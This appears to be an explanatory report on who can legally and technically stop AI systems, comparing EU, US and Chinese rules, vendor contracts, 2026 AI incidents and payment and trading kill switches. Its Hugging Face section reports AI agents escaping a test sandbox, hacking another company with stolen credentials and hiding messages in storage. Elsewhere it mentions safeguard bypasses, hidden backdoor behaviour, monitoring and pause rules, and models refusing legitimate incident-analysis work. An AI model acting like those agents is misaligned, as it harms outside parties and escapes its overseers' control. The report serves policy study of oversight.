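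In its guidance on the new powers, the European Commission says it prefers to start with technical dialogue with developers and keeps its other powers for cases in which dialogue is not enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The office has also opened a channel through which companies that build on a model can report problems with it. The vendor could use this channel to report the faulty update, but a report does not oblige anyone to restore the older version.

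It is unclear whether these powers cover a model that does damage before its developer has released it. By October 2026 the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. The Act generally exempts research and testing before release, and a power to take models off the market is poorly suited to stopping an unreleased one.

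### The United States and China

No US federal statute written for AI gives officials a general power to order an AI system shut down. The AI Kill Switch Act would create that power, but it is still a bill. State laws on the most advanced models mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to a million dollars per violation, but the law does not provide for shutdown orders. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027.

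American authorities have more power where a general law already covers the product or the company. Vehicle, medical-device and consumer-product regulators can order recalls of defective goods, including some with software defects. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In a 2023 settlement, it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security surveillance, but this came years after the conduct at issue.

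A licence allows a much faster halt. Three weeks after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, California's motor-vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits with immediate effect. The department did not need to control the cars, because Cruise could no longer lawfully run them without safety drivers on board. Everyone also knew whom to notify. No comparable permit exists for the loan program or the payments agent.

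Export controls can also take effect quickly. In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it immediately needed a licence to sell its most advanced chips to China. Restricting access for some can lead to a halt for everyone, as when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5.

Since August 2023, China has put the duty to stop on the company that offers the service. Under its interim measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. A provider that finds a customer using the service illegally must warn the customer, restrict functions, or suspend or end the service. Regulators can order a suspension if a provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. If a service from abroad does not comply, the internet regulator can have other organisations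 take technical measures against it without having to go through the foreign developer. The interim measures chiefly target content and apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they would not cover a bank's internal loan program.

### What the contracts allow

For most systems in use today, the right to halt comes only from a contract. Cloud and model companies give themselves broad rights to do so in their terms. AWS's standard customer agreement has long allowed AWS to suspend an account immediately on notice if the customer's use threatens security, could harm AWS's systems or other customers, or could expose AWS to liability. To end the agreement without such a reason, AWS must give 30 days' notice. Anthropic's commercial terms, as they stood in 2025, allowed Anthropic to suspend access if it suspected misuse, if the service was attacked, or if the law forbade supplying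 the customer. Anthropic promised to make reasonable efforts to give notice and excluded liability for the customer's losses.

These clauses allow the supplier to carry out a halt but do not require it to. The bank is not a customer of the program's host. If the bank asks the host to suspend the vendor's account, the host may do so when one of its own conditions is met, but it may also decline.

The same problem recurs wherever a reseller stands between developer and client. Suppose a bank has a contract with a vendor, the vendor has one with a cloud company, and the cloud company has one with the developer. The developer's right to suspend service normally applies to its own customer, the cloud company. The bank cannot invoke that right or demand that the developer restore service. The vendor may have promised the bank 30 days' warning of any interruption, even though the vendor's own supplier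 can cut it off the same day. Interruptions can also start with the developer's suppliers, and Anthropic's 2025 terms let it suspend customers if one of its own suppliers had suspended it.

Clients have started to ask for their own right to stop AI systems. One reason, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava told TechTarget, is that large companies do not always know when a vendor has switched on AI features in software they already use. She advises them to decide in advance when to slow a system and when to stop it, so that a halt does not cripple technology they have paid for. Contracts also have to set out who is responsible if a system causes harm. When a client has retrained a vendor's model on its own data, showing whose contribution caused the harm may be very hard. Bhargava notes that some states will not accept the defence that the AI did it.

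For the payments agent, a useful clause would bind the vendor to the duty manager's order and the fifteen-minute deadline, and protect the vendor from claims if the alarm turns out to be false. It would also require the vendor to obtain matching rights from its suppliers. Otherwise, the vendor could promise the bank a return to the older model but be unable to deliver it.

### Two Microsoft suspensions

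Microsoft used its rights as a host twice in 2025, in cases that had little to do with faulty AI. In August, the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. An earlier review, announced in May, had found no evidence that its technology was used to harm people in Gaza, though the company admitted it could see little of what customers did on their own systems.

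Microsoft opened a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. Other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity, continued. Smith wrote that the company had examined its own business records and not the customer's content. The halt was narrow and had a clear basis in the contract, but it depended on journalists to discover the breach and came seven weeks after they published. The Guardian reported that the unit had by then moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre.

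The other customer was Nayara Energy, which has about 8% of India's refining capacity and is roughly 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and within days Microsoft cut off the company's email and collaboration tools. Nayara argued in the Delhi High Court that Microsoft had acted without notice, had denied it access to its own data, and had no duty under American or Indian law to apply European sanctions. Microsoft restored the services at the end of July, before the court had ruled.

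Microsoft was able to suspend Nayara's accounts because it controlled them, even though Nayara had paid for its licences and both the company and its refinery were in India. The court case may have sped up the restoration, but it produced no judgment on whether Microsoft had been entitled to act.

### Legal right against technical means

Public authorities are in the opposite position to Microsoft. The Commission can request the withdrawal of a model used across Europe, but it has no access to the servers. It must also know enough about the model to justify the request. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If a developer disputes the Commission's findings, the model can keep running while the two sides argue, unless the threat of a fine persuades the developer to switch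 it off.

On the Monday of the double payments, the bank has rights only over its own payments and service. Whether it may order the vendor to freeze the queue depends entirely on their contract. The developer owes the bank nothing, and both hosts may leave their parts of the system running unless their own terms or a valid order require otherwise. The AI Act would give no authority an obvious ground to intervene, since the agent is not high-risk and paying companies' bills twice does not endanger anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. If the vendor's contract has no halt clause, the bank's best option is to call the vendor's engineers and ask them to freeze the queue.

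## Who stopped what in the AI disputes and incidents of 2026?

Three episodes in 2026 raised the same questions with far more at stake than a duplicate payment. The Pentagon accused an AI developer of having a switch that the developer says does not exist. After the US Commerce Department sent a letter to one company, two models became unavailable worldwide. Agents running on OpenAI's models spent days inside another company's systems before OpenAI knew they were there.

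### Anthropic and the Pentagon

By early 2026 the US military was using Claude on classified networks, in an arrangement much like the bank's. Anthropic had trained the model, AWS supplied the machines, and Palantir had built Claude into its own software, which the military used. Anthropic's usage policy banned mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic would not drop either ban.

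On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, most of them immediately and the Pentagon within six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. The Pentagon also cancelled a $200 million contract.

Anthropic received the formal designation in two letters on 4 March. The law firm Wiley explains in *ICYMI*, its summary of the litigation, that each letter relied on a different statute, so Anthropic had to fight in two courts. It challenged one designation in a federal district court in San Francisco. The other rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Hickey (2026) notes in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that this act lets a company take its challenge to the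 D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

The government's case in both courts concerned a halt that had not happened. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable Claude, or pre-emptively alter its behaviour, before or during a military operation if the company decided somebody was crossing its red lines. A commander could then lose a tool mid-fight because a supplier disapproved of the mission.

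Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit in a 96-page filing in April, partly in reply to the judges' questions, that it has no "back door or remote kill switch" in classified systems. Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) reports the company's claim that it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is running there. Anthropic also said that it cannot see what the military does with Claude and that the Pentagon can test each model before deploying it, according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). A month earlier, Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, had told the San Francisco court that any update needed approval from the government and its cloud provider.

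Anthropic's account is the more convincing one on the question of a live switch, because a developer has no remote control over a copy on an isolated network. The worry about changes made in advance is harder to dismiss. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a paper by Anthropic's own researchers, showed that a model can carry hidden behaviour that survives later safety training, so a customer's tests might miss it. This risk applies to any developer whose model the Pentagon runs, including whichever one replaces Anthropic. It is a good reason to test models hard and keep a second supplier, but it is little evidence about whether Anthropic in particular would sabotage a model. Anthropic does keep ordinary commercial leverage, since it can decline to supply the next version.

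The Pentagon had the right and the means to stop using Claude at any time. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, used this point against the government, saying that if it was worried about the chain of command, it could stop using the product.

The military was slow to stop using Claude. The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces used it in the strikes on Iran that began within hours of Trump's order. The Pentagon had six months, until late August, because it needed a replacement and Palantir had to rework its software. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. The State Department, which only had an office chatbot to replace, switched to an OpenAI model within days. By April, Axios reported, the administration was moving to deploy Anthropic's new Mythos model across the federal government, while its lawyers were still defending the label in court.

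The courts have split. On 26 March Lin granted a preliminary injunction that blocked the wider ban, and the government removed the labels at issue in that case. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports. According to MeriTalk, the two decisions meant that Anthropic could not take Pentagon contracts but could keep working for other agencies, and that defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

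At a hearing on 19 May, two of the three appeals judges questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth's judgement at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In late August, Anthropic won again before a single judge, who blocked the blacklist. Axios expected the government to appeal and noted that the D.C. Circuit case was still open. The Pentagon kept the label in place anyway, according to the OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident database. The Pentagon was presumably relying on the statute that the D.C. Circuit was still considering.

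### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government order caused Anthropic to switch off two models on 12 June, less than five hours after the order arrived. It came from a different part of the government than the Pentagon, which had called Anthropic a risk less than four months earlier because the company might switch a model off.

The legal instrument was an "is-informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses such letters to tell an individual company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter invoked two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b), a regulation, lets the department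 require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

The licence requirement extended beyond those countries to every foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to the Miami Herald, the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

The government made the legal threat. Anthropic decided to shut the models down for everyone, which the letter had not told it to do, because it could not sort its users by nationality. Anthropic and its cloud resellers carried out the shutdown.

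Few legal tools work this quickly. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, said these letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. If that period began when the letter arrived, Anthropic took about three times as long.

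The two sides disagreed about whether there was any danger. According to Mayer Brown, the order came after a US company warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and gained access to its hacking abilities. The law firm doesn't name the company, but Axios' headline about the affair mentions Amazon. If Amazon gave the warning, it was selling the model it warned about.

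Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, known flaws, and said other public models could find them too. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said the government had assessed the risk itself. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to another part of the Commerce Department.

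Lawyers also doubted that the department had the power it was using. Foreign customers of Fable receive only the model's answers, never the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rules treat dealings with a foreigner inside the United States as an export only when somebody "releases" technology or source code to that person, and the export bureau itself wrote in 2016 that potential access is not a release.

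The department would most likely reply that access is a slow way of taking the technology, because a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The essay's answer is that the same rules exempt a program's object code, the form that a computer runs, even though a patient expert can work back from it to the source code. If that possibility does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model one.

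Mayer Brown also notes that three of the bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules, and that Congress was considering a bill to extend the rules to remote access. Such a bill would hardly be necessary if the government already had that power.

These doubts did not delay the halt. Anthropic objected publicly but complied. It said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set by statute. It also said that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers.

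The cloud resellers had little choice. The letter went to Anthropic, but a reseller that kept serving foreigners after Anthropic had lost the right to do so would itself have taken a serious legal risk.

Clients had no control over the order, but they could do much to limit its effects. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggested that they find every tool that called either model, including tools that reached it through another vendor's product, and reroute the work or disable the connection. Claude Opus 4.8 remained available. The firm warned that a substitute might need fresh testing and could conflict with promises clients had made to their own customers. It also told clients to check whether any provider would keep sending requests to a suspended model unless the client intervened.

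The only remedy clients abroad could use on their own was to switch models. The letter shut out British users, among others, and the case came up in the House of Commons on 16 June. On 18 June members of the US House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick about what the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called a significant new application of export controls. On 23 June Legion Legaltech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order.

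The government loosened the order before lifting it. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed. American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure thus regained access to Mythos 5 while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after his first letter and a week into the lawsuit. Anthropic announced that it would begin restoring access the next day, in a notice that Willison (2026) reproduces. The withdrawal did not settle whether access to a model is an export, so nothing in this episode would stop the department from sending another such letter.

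### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see their full abilities. The agents went looking for the test's answers on Hugging Face's servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they escaped their isolated environment through previously unknown flaws in a software service there, after OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

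Most of the following dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The time of the agents' last action comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes Hugging Face's reconstruction.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI | On-call staff look into an alert and advise that the test can continue |
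| 11 July | The agents | They begin to compromise Hugging Face's live systems |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Hugging Face | The agents' last recorded action, after the security team cuts network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | It discloses the intrusion without knowing the source |
| 17 July | OpenAI | It asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI | A security tool raises an alert about unusual activity |
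| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI | Responders begin to stop the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI | It connects the two incidents, tells Hugging Face and blocks new runs |
| 23 July | OpenAI | Staff report that all work with this family of models has shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI | It stops all training and use of the main model involved and its derivatives |
| 29 July | OpenAI | It finds and shuts down one more version |

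Hugging Face was the first to notice the compromise. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts flagged it. The company then revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it.

Cutting the network ended the break-in but did not stop the agents, which were running on OpenAI's machines. Six days later OpenAI was still running the same test. Hugging Face could not stop those runs and did not know whom to ask. In its statement of 16 July, Hugging Face said that it could not tell which model was behind the attack and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. Agent identifiers of the kind researchers have proposed would probably not have helped, because the agents were using credentials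 that belonged to Hugging Face's own users.

Those credentials revealed the connection. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face keys among files the agents had stored with an outside service. When they contacted Hugging Face, it confirmed that it had already replaced two of the same keys and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

The published accounts do not fully agree on OpenAI's role. OpenAI (2026), in its first statement on 21 July, credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems, but also said OpenAI's security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI recognized its agent's role only after Hugging Face's public post, and that the companies first communicated on 20 July. OpenAI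 told Reuters that its reporting contained inaccuracies but did not specify them.

Much of this is consistent if the two companies detected different things. Hugging Face caught the agents in its own systems around 11 July, while OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned later activity inside OpenAI, with no known link to the break-in. In its message of 17 July, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer, which suggests it did not yet know that the agents were its own.

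OpenAI halted the runs in stages. Responders first tried to stop them five and a half hours after the alert. In that time the agents took over more of OpenAI's research systems, and one group solved the challenge it was working on at 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs. Overnight, the responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents were using to exchange messages.

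All of this happened inside one company, OpenAI, which owned the models and the test and controlled the environment in which they ran. It had the legal right and the ordinary technical means to stop the models, yet it took ten days to shut down the last known version.

Other companies had controls of their own. The agents had used accounts on four outside services, and they ran part of the attack from an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. Modal or its customer could presumably have closed the application if either had known about the attack. Anthropic's controls also affected the response, without anyone at Anthropic making a decision. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but they refused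 much of the work because of their safeguards. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines.

### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

OpenAI's timeline records an alert on 27 June. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using a shared software service to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. OpenAI could have stopped the run, but the on-call staff advised that this was not required.

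OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) sets out the company's 30-minute rule. The rule applies when the monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary and pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI also aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of detecting the behaviour, so a pause might come about an hour after detection.

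The monitoring covers evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the stronger model that followed, it covers all use that involves tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required for the activities it covers.

Under the rule, the activity must now pause unless somebody can show that the alarm is false, whereas in June the test continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. If the rule had been in force on 19 July and that day's alert had counted as highest priority, the responders would have had to pause the runs by about 12:33, five hours before they began to. It is less certain that the rule would have required a pause on 27 June. The activity was real, so nobody could have called it a false alarm, but a sweep of the internal network might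 not have counted as a violation of a critical boundary.

Such a rule depends on a monitor to notice the problem and on people to pause the work, with no automatic cut-off if they don't. It is also OpenAI's own policy, so OpenAI can change it. The published procedure gives an outside victim no way to start the thirty-minute clock. If Hugging Face had guessed the source on 12 July and telephoned OpenAI, the clock would not have started until OpenAI's own system raised an alert.

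The technical report, which came out eight days after the new procedure, covers part of this. In it, OpenAI promises to settle who at the company may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. OpenAI still had to settle these points after the breach, which suggests that its staff were unsure of them during it. The company did show that it was now willing to delay its own work. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. In Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act followed the breach.

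### The four conditions in the three cases

Knowledge, stop authority, stop capability and willingness came apart differently each time.

| | Claude at the Pentagon | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Anthropic says it could not see how the military used Claude | The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger | Hugging Face by about 11 July, OpenAI from 19 July |
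| Stop authority | The Pentagon, over its own use; a judge blocked the wider ban | The Commerce Department, on doubtful legal grounds | Each company, over its own systems |
| Stop capability | The military and its suppliers; Anthropic denies having any | Anthropic and the cloud resellers | Hugging Face over its network, OpenAI over the agents |
| Willingness | The military kept using Claude during the phase-out | Anthropic objected but obeyed | OpenAI let the test run in June and stopped it in July |
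| Time | Up to six months | Under five hours | Two days at Hugging Face; at OpenAI, five and a half hours to begin and ten days to finish |

The fastest full halt had the most doubtful legal basis. Commerce had no access to the servers and may have had no right to issue the order, but it could threaten prosecution, and Anthropic could get both models withdrawn everywhere that evening. Commerce and Anthropic did not have to agree on the danger or the law first. In the bank's case, a vendor that argues with a customer for days would probably obey a regulator's letter the same afternoon and argue afterwards. Because the recipient complies before arguing, a mistaken order works just as well as a correct one.

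The Pentagon had fewer obstacles to a halt than anyone else. It wanted to stop using Claude, had every right to, and could switch it off without anyone's help, but it had no replacement. An organization in that position stops only as fast as it can get a replacement working, so a dedicated off switch would not have let the Pentagon stop any sooner.

In the Hugging Face case, Hugging Face and OpenAI together had all the controls they needed to stop the agents, but they didn't learn that they were dealing with the same agents until a week after the attack ended. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, later wrote that the company had suspected a frontier lab, meaning one of the few developers of the most advanced models, because the agent was so sophisticated. That left few companies to contact. If the labs had kept a contact responsible for confirming whether an agent was theirs, OpenAI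 might have started looking several days sooner, although its answer would have been only as reliable as its own records.

Restarting a system can depend on different people from stopping it. OpenAI could decide for itself which workloads to switch back on, one at a time. Anthropic withdrew Fable in one evening, but it could not restore access for foreign customers until the Commerce Department reversed its decision 18 days later. American customers waited just as long, although Anthropic had always been free to serve them under the letter.

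## Who can stop a payment or a runaway trading program?

Banks and stock exchanges run shared systems too, and they have had decades to settle who may stop what. When the bank's agent pays a supplier 4,200 euros by card, five parties take part: the customer who holds the card, the supplier, the supplier's bank, the card network and the bank that issued the card, which in this example also offers the agent.

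### A card payment, step by step

The supplier's payment page sends the card details and amount to the supplier's bank, which forwards the request to the network. The network routes it to the issuer, which approves or declines it, usually within a few seconds. Approval reserves the money but does not move it. Later, often the same night, the supplier's bank submits its approved payments. The network then works out what the banks owe each other, and they settle a day or two afterwards.

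| Party | How it can block the payment | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Freezes the card or lowers its limit | The issuer approves |
| Supplier | Cancels the sale | Its bank submits the payment; after that it can only refund |
| Supplier's bank | Refuses to forward or submit the payment, or drops the supplier as a client | It submits the payment |
| Network | Rejects the request, or suspends a bank from the network | The issuer approves, in most cases |
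| Issuer | Declines the request | It approves |

A card payment becomes final at different times for different parties. The issuer generally has to pay once it has approved a payment, and the banks do not undo a settlement between themselves. But the issuer can still dispute the payment on its customer's behalf, commonly for up to 120 days, and if it wins, the money comes back along the same chain. This process, called a chargeback, covers fraud, goods that never arrived and merchants that charged a card twice by mistake. The payments agent's duplicates do not fit these categories well, because each supplier charged the card only because the agent told it to. A cooperative supplier is more useful than the dispute rules, since it can cancel a duplicate charge before any money moves if it notices the duplicate before its bank submits that day's payments.

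Instant bank transfers have no such interval. In the euro area, banks must deliver them within ten seconds, at any hour of any day. If the agent had paid by instant transfer, the 20 payments in transit would have arrived before the bookkeeper's call connected. Under European payment rules, the sending bank can ask for the money back for reasons that include duplicate payment, but the recipient generally has to agree.

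A request to stop a payment can fail even when the theft is obvious. In February 2016, thieves used stolen credentials to order transfers of nearly $1 billion from the Bangladesh central bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Most of the orders failed, but $81 million reached a bank branch in Manila. The branch received Bangladesh's request to stop payment while much of the money was still in accounts there, but kept paying it out. Since October 2024, British banks that suspect fraud have been allowed to hold a payment for up to three extra days before sending it, while they can still stop it.

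### Cutting a bank off the network

A network can also halt one of its members. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative owned by its member banks, carries payment messages between more than 11,000 financial institutions but holds no money. A bank that loses its connection to SWIFT keeps its accounts but has no easy way to tell foreign banks whom to pay.

On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and several European governments announced that selected Russian banks would lose access to SWIFT. The EU then adopted a regulation that named seven banks and set a date, and SWIFT disconnected them on 12 March. SWIFT describes itself as neutral and leaves decisions on sanctions to governments. As a Belgian company, it has to obey EU law whoever owns it, and its members, some of them Russian, did not vote on the matter.

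Governments had the authority to order the cutoff, and the operator had the ability to carry it out. This arrangement worked because the order was lawful, named its targets and went to an operator that could not refuse. Governments deliberately left out Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Gazprombank at first, because Europe paid for Russian energy through them and had no replacement for the gas. The seven banks that were cut off had ten days to prepare, and they could still reach willing partners through other channels, including a messaging system that Russia had been building since 2014. Some cryptocurrency systems have no central operator to receive such an order but appoint emergency councils that can pause them.

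### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

A trading program can do more damage in ten seconds than a card thief can in a week. The best-documented case is Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. This account follows the 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which sets out the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator.

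Knight's router, SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had not used since 2003, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. Nobody checked the copying, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

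On that server, the flag therefore activated Power Peg. The function originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, so the function no longer stopped when the order was filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but SMARS did not receive that information. The payments agent has much the same fault, because it has lost track of which bills it has paid.

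Knight's router, SMARS, turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders in about 45 minutes and made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. Getting out of these positions cost Knight more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute the router ran. Knight merged with a competitor within a year.

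Knight had several chances to stop it. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, its system sent staff 97 automated emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block orders. The monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

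The engineers then looked for the fault while the router went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which made things worse because those servers still held Power Peg, and incoming orders now activated it there too. Returning to an earlier version is usually sensible, and it is what the payments agent needs from its developer, but Knight made the mistake of trying it before stopping the orders.

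Knight owned the router, SMARS, and had the right to disconnect it. But according to the order, the firm had no procedure for halting SMARS and had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight knew how to build an automatic cut-off, since some strategies in one of its trading groups shut down when their losses or gains passed a limit, but it had not put one on the router.

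Nobody else was well placed to act. Knight's customers had sent ordinary orders. An exchange could have cut Knight's connection, but each exchange saw only its own share of the orders. Those orders were individually valid and came from a large, familiar broker. A halt triggered by a market-wide fall would not have helped either, because Knight was buying some stocks and selling others in similar amounts.

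### Who holds the cut-offs in trading

Knight was breaking an existing rule. Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), requires brokers to have controls that reject orders over a preset financial limit, orders of an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates before they reach the exchange. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" to comply, a drafting error he did not notice. SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight, the SEC's first enforcement of the rule.

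With narrow exceptions, the rule requires the financial and regulatory checks to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", even when the orders come from a customer's program. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that only the broker may adjust the checks during the day. A broker may use software from an outside company, but that company must be independent of the customer. A customer therefore cannot loosen a check that might block its own orders.

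FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own supervisory body, lists common failures by brokers in its *Market Access Rule*. Some firms rely on a vendor's controls without understanding how they work, and some let an exchange set their limits. FINRA recommends regularly checking that "hard blocks", which stop an order outright, trigger when they should.

A warning that a trader can click away is a much weaker control. On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London, who meant to sell $58 million of shares, entered an order for $444 billion. A pop-up window showed hundreds of warnings, which the trader could dismiss all at once. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled. Prices fell sharply across Europe, especially in the Nordic countries. British regulators fined the bank nearly £62 million.

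Under Article 12 of the EU's rules for trading firms, which Britain kept after Brexit as part of *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a firm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader, desk or client each order came from, so it can cancel only the orders from a particular source. Researchers want identifiers for AI agents for the same reason.

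*Kill functionality* (2017), from ESMA, the EU's financial-markets regulator, explains that a trading firm may meet the legal requirement for a kill function with a combination of switches and procedures across different systems, rather than a single switch. The firm should halt gradually where an abrupt withdrawal could itself disturb the market, but "a single decision" by the firm must be enough to withdraw all its orders or any subset of them.

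ESMA has since addressed the bank's difficulty with its vendor. Under its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a firm that uses somebody else's algorithm remains fully responsible for it, and its contract should give it the "unconditional capacity" to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent or help. The firm should also consider retesting after a change to the kill switch's logic. The briefing is non-binding guidance for supervisors, and it covers trading algorithms, not programs that pay invoices. A bank could still include the same suspension clause in its AI contracts.

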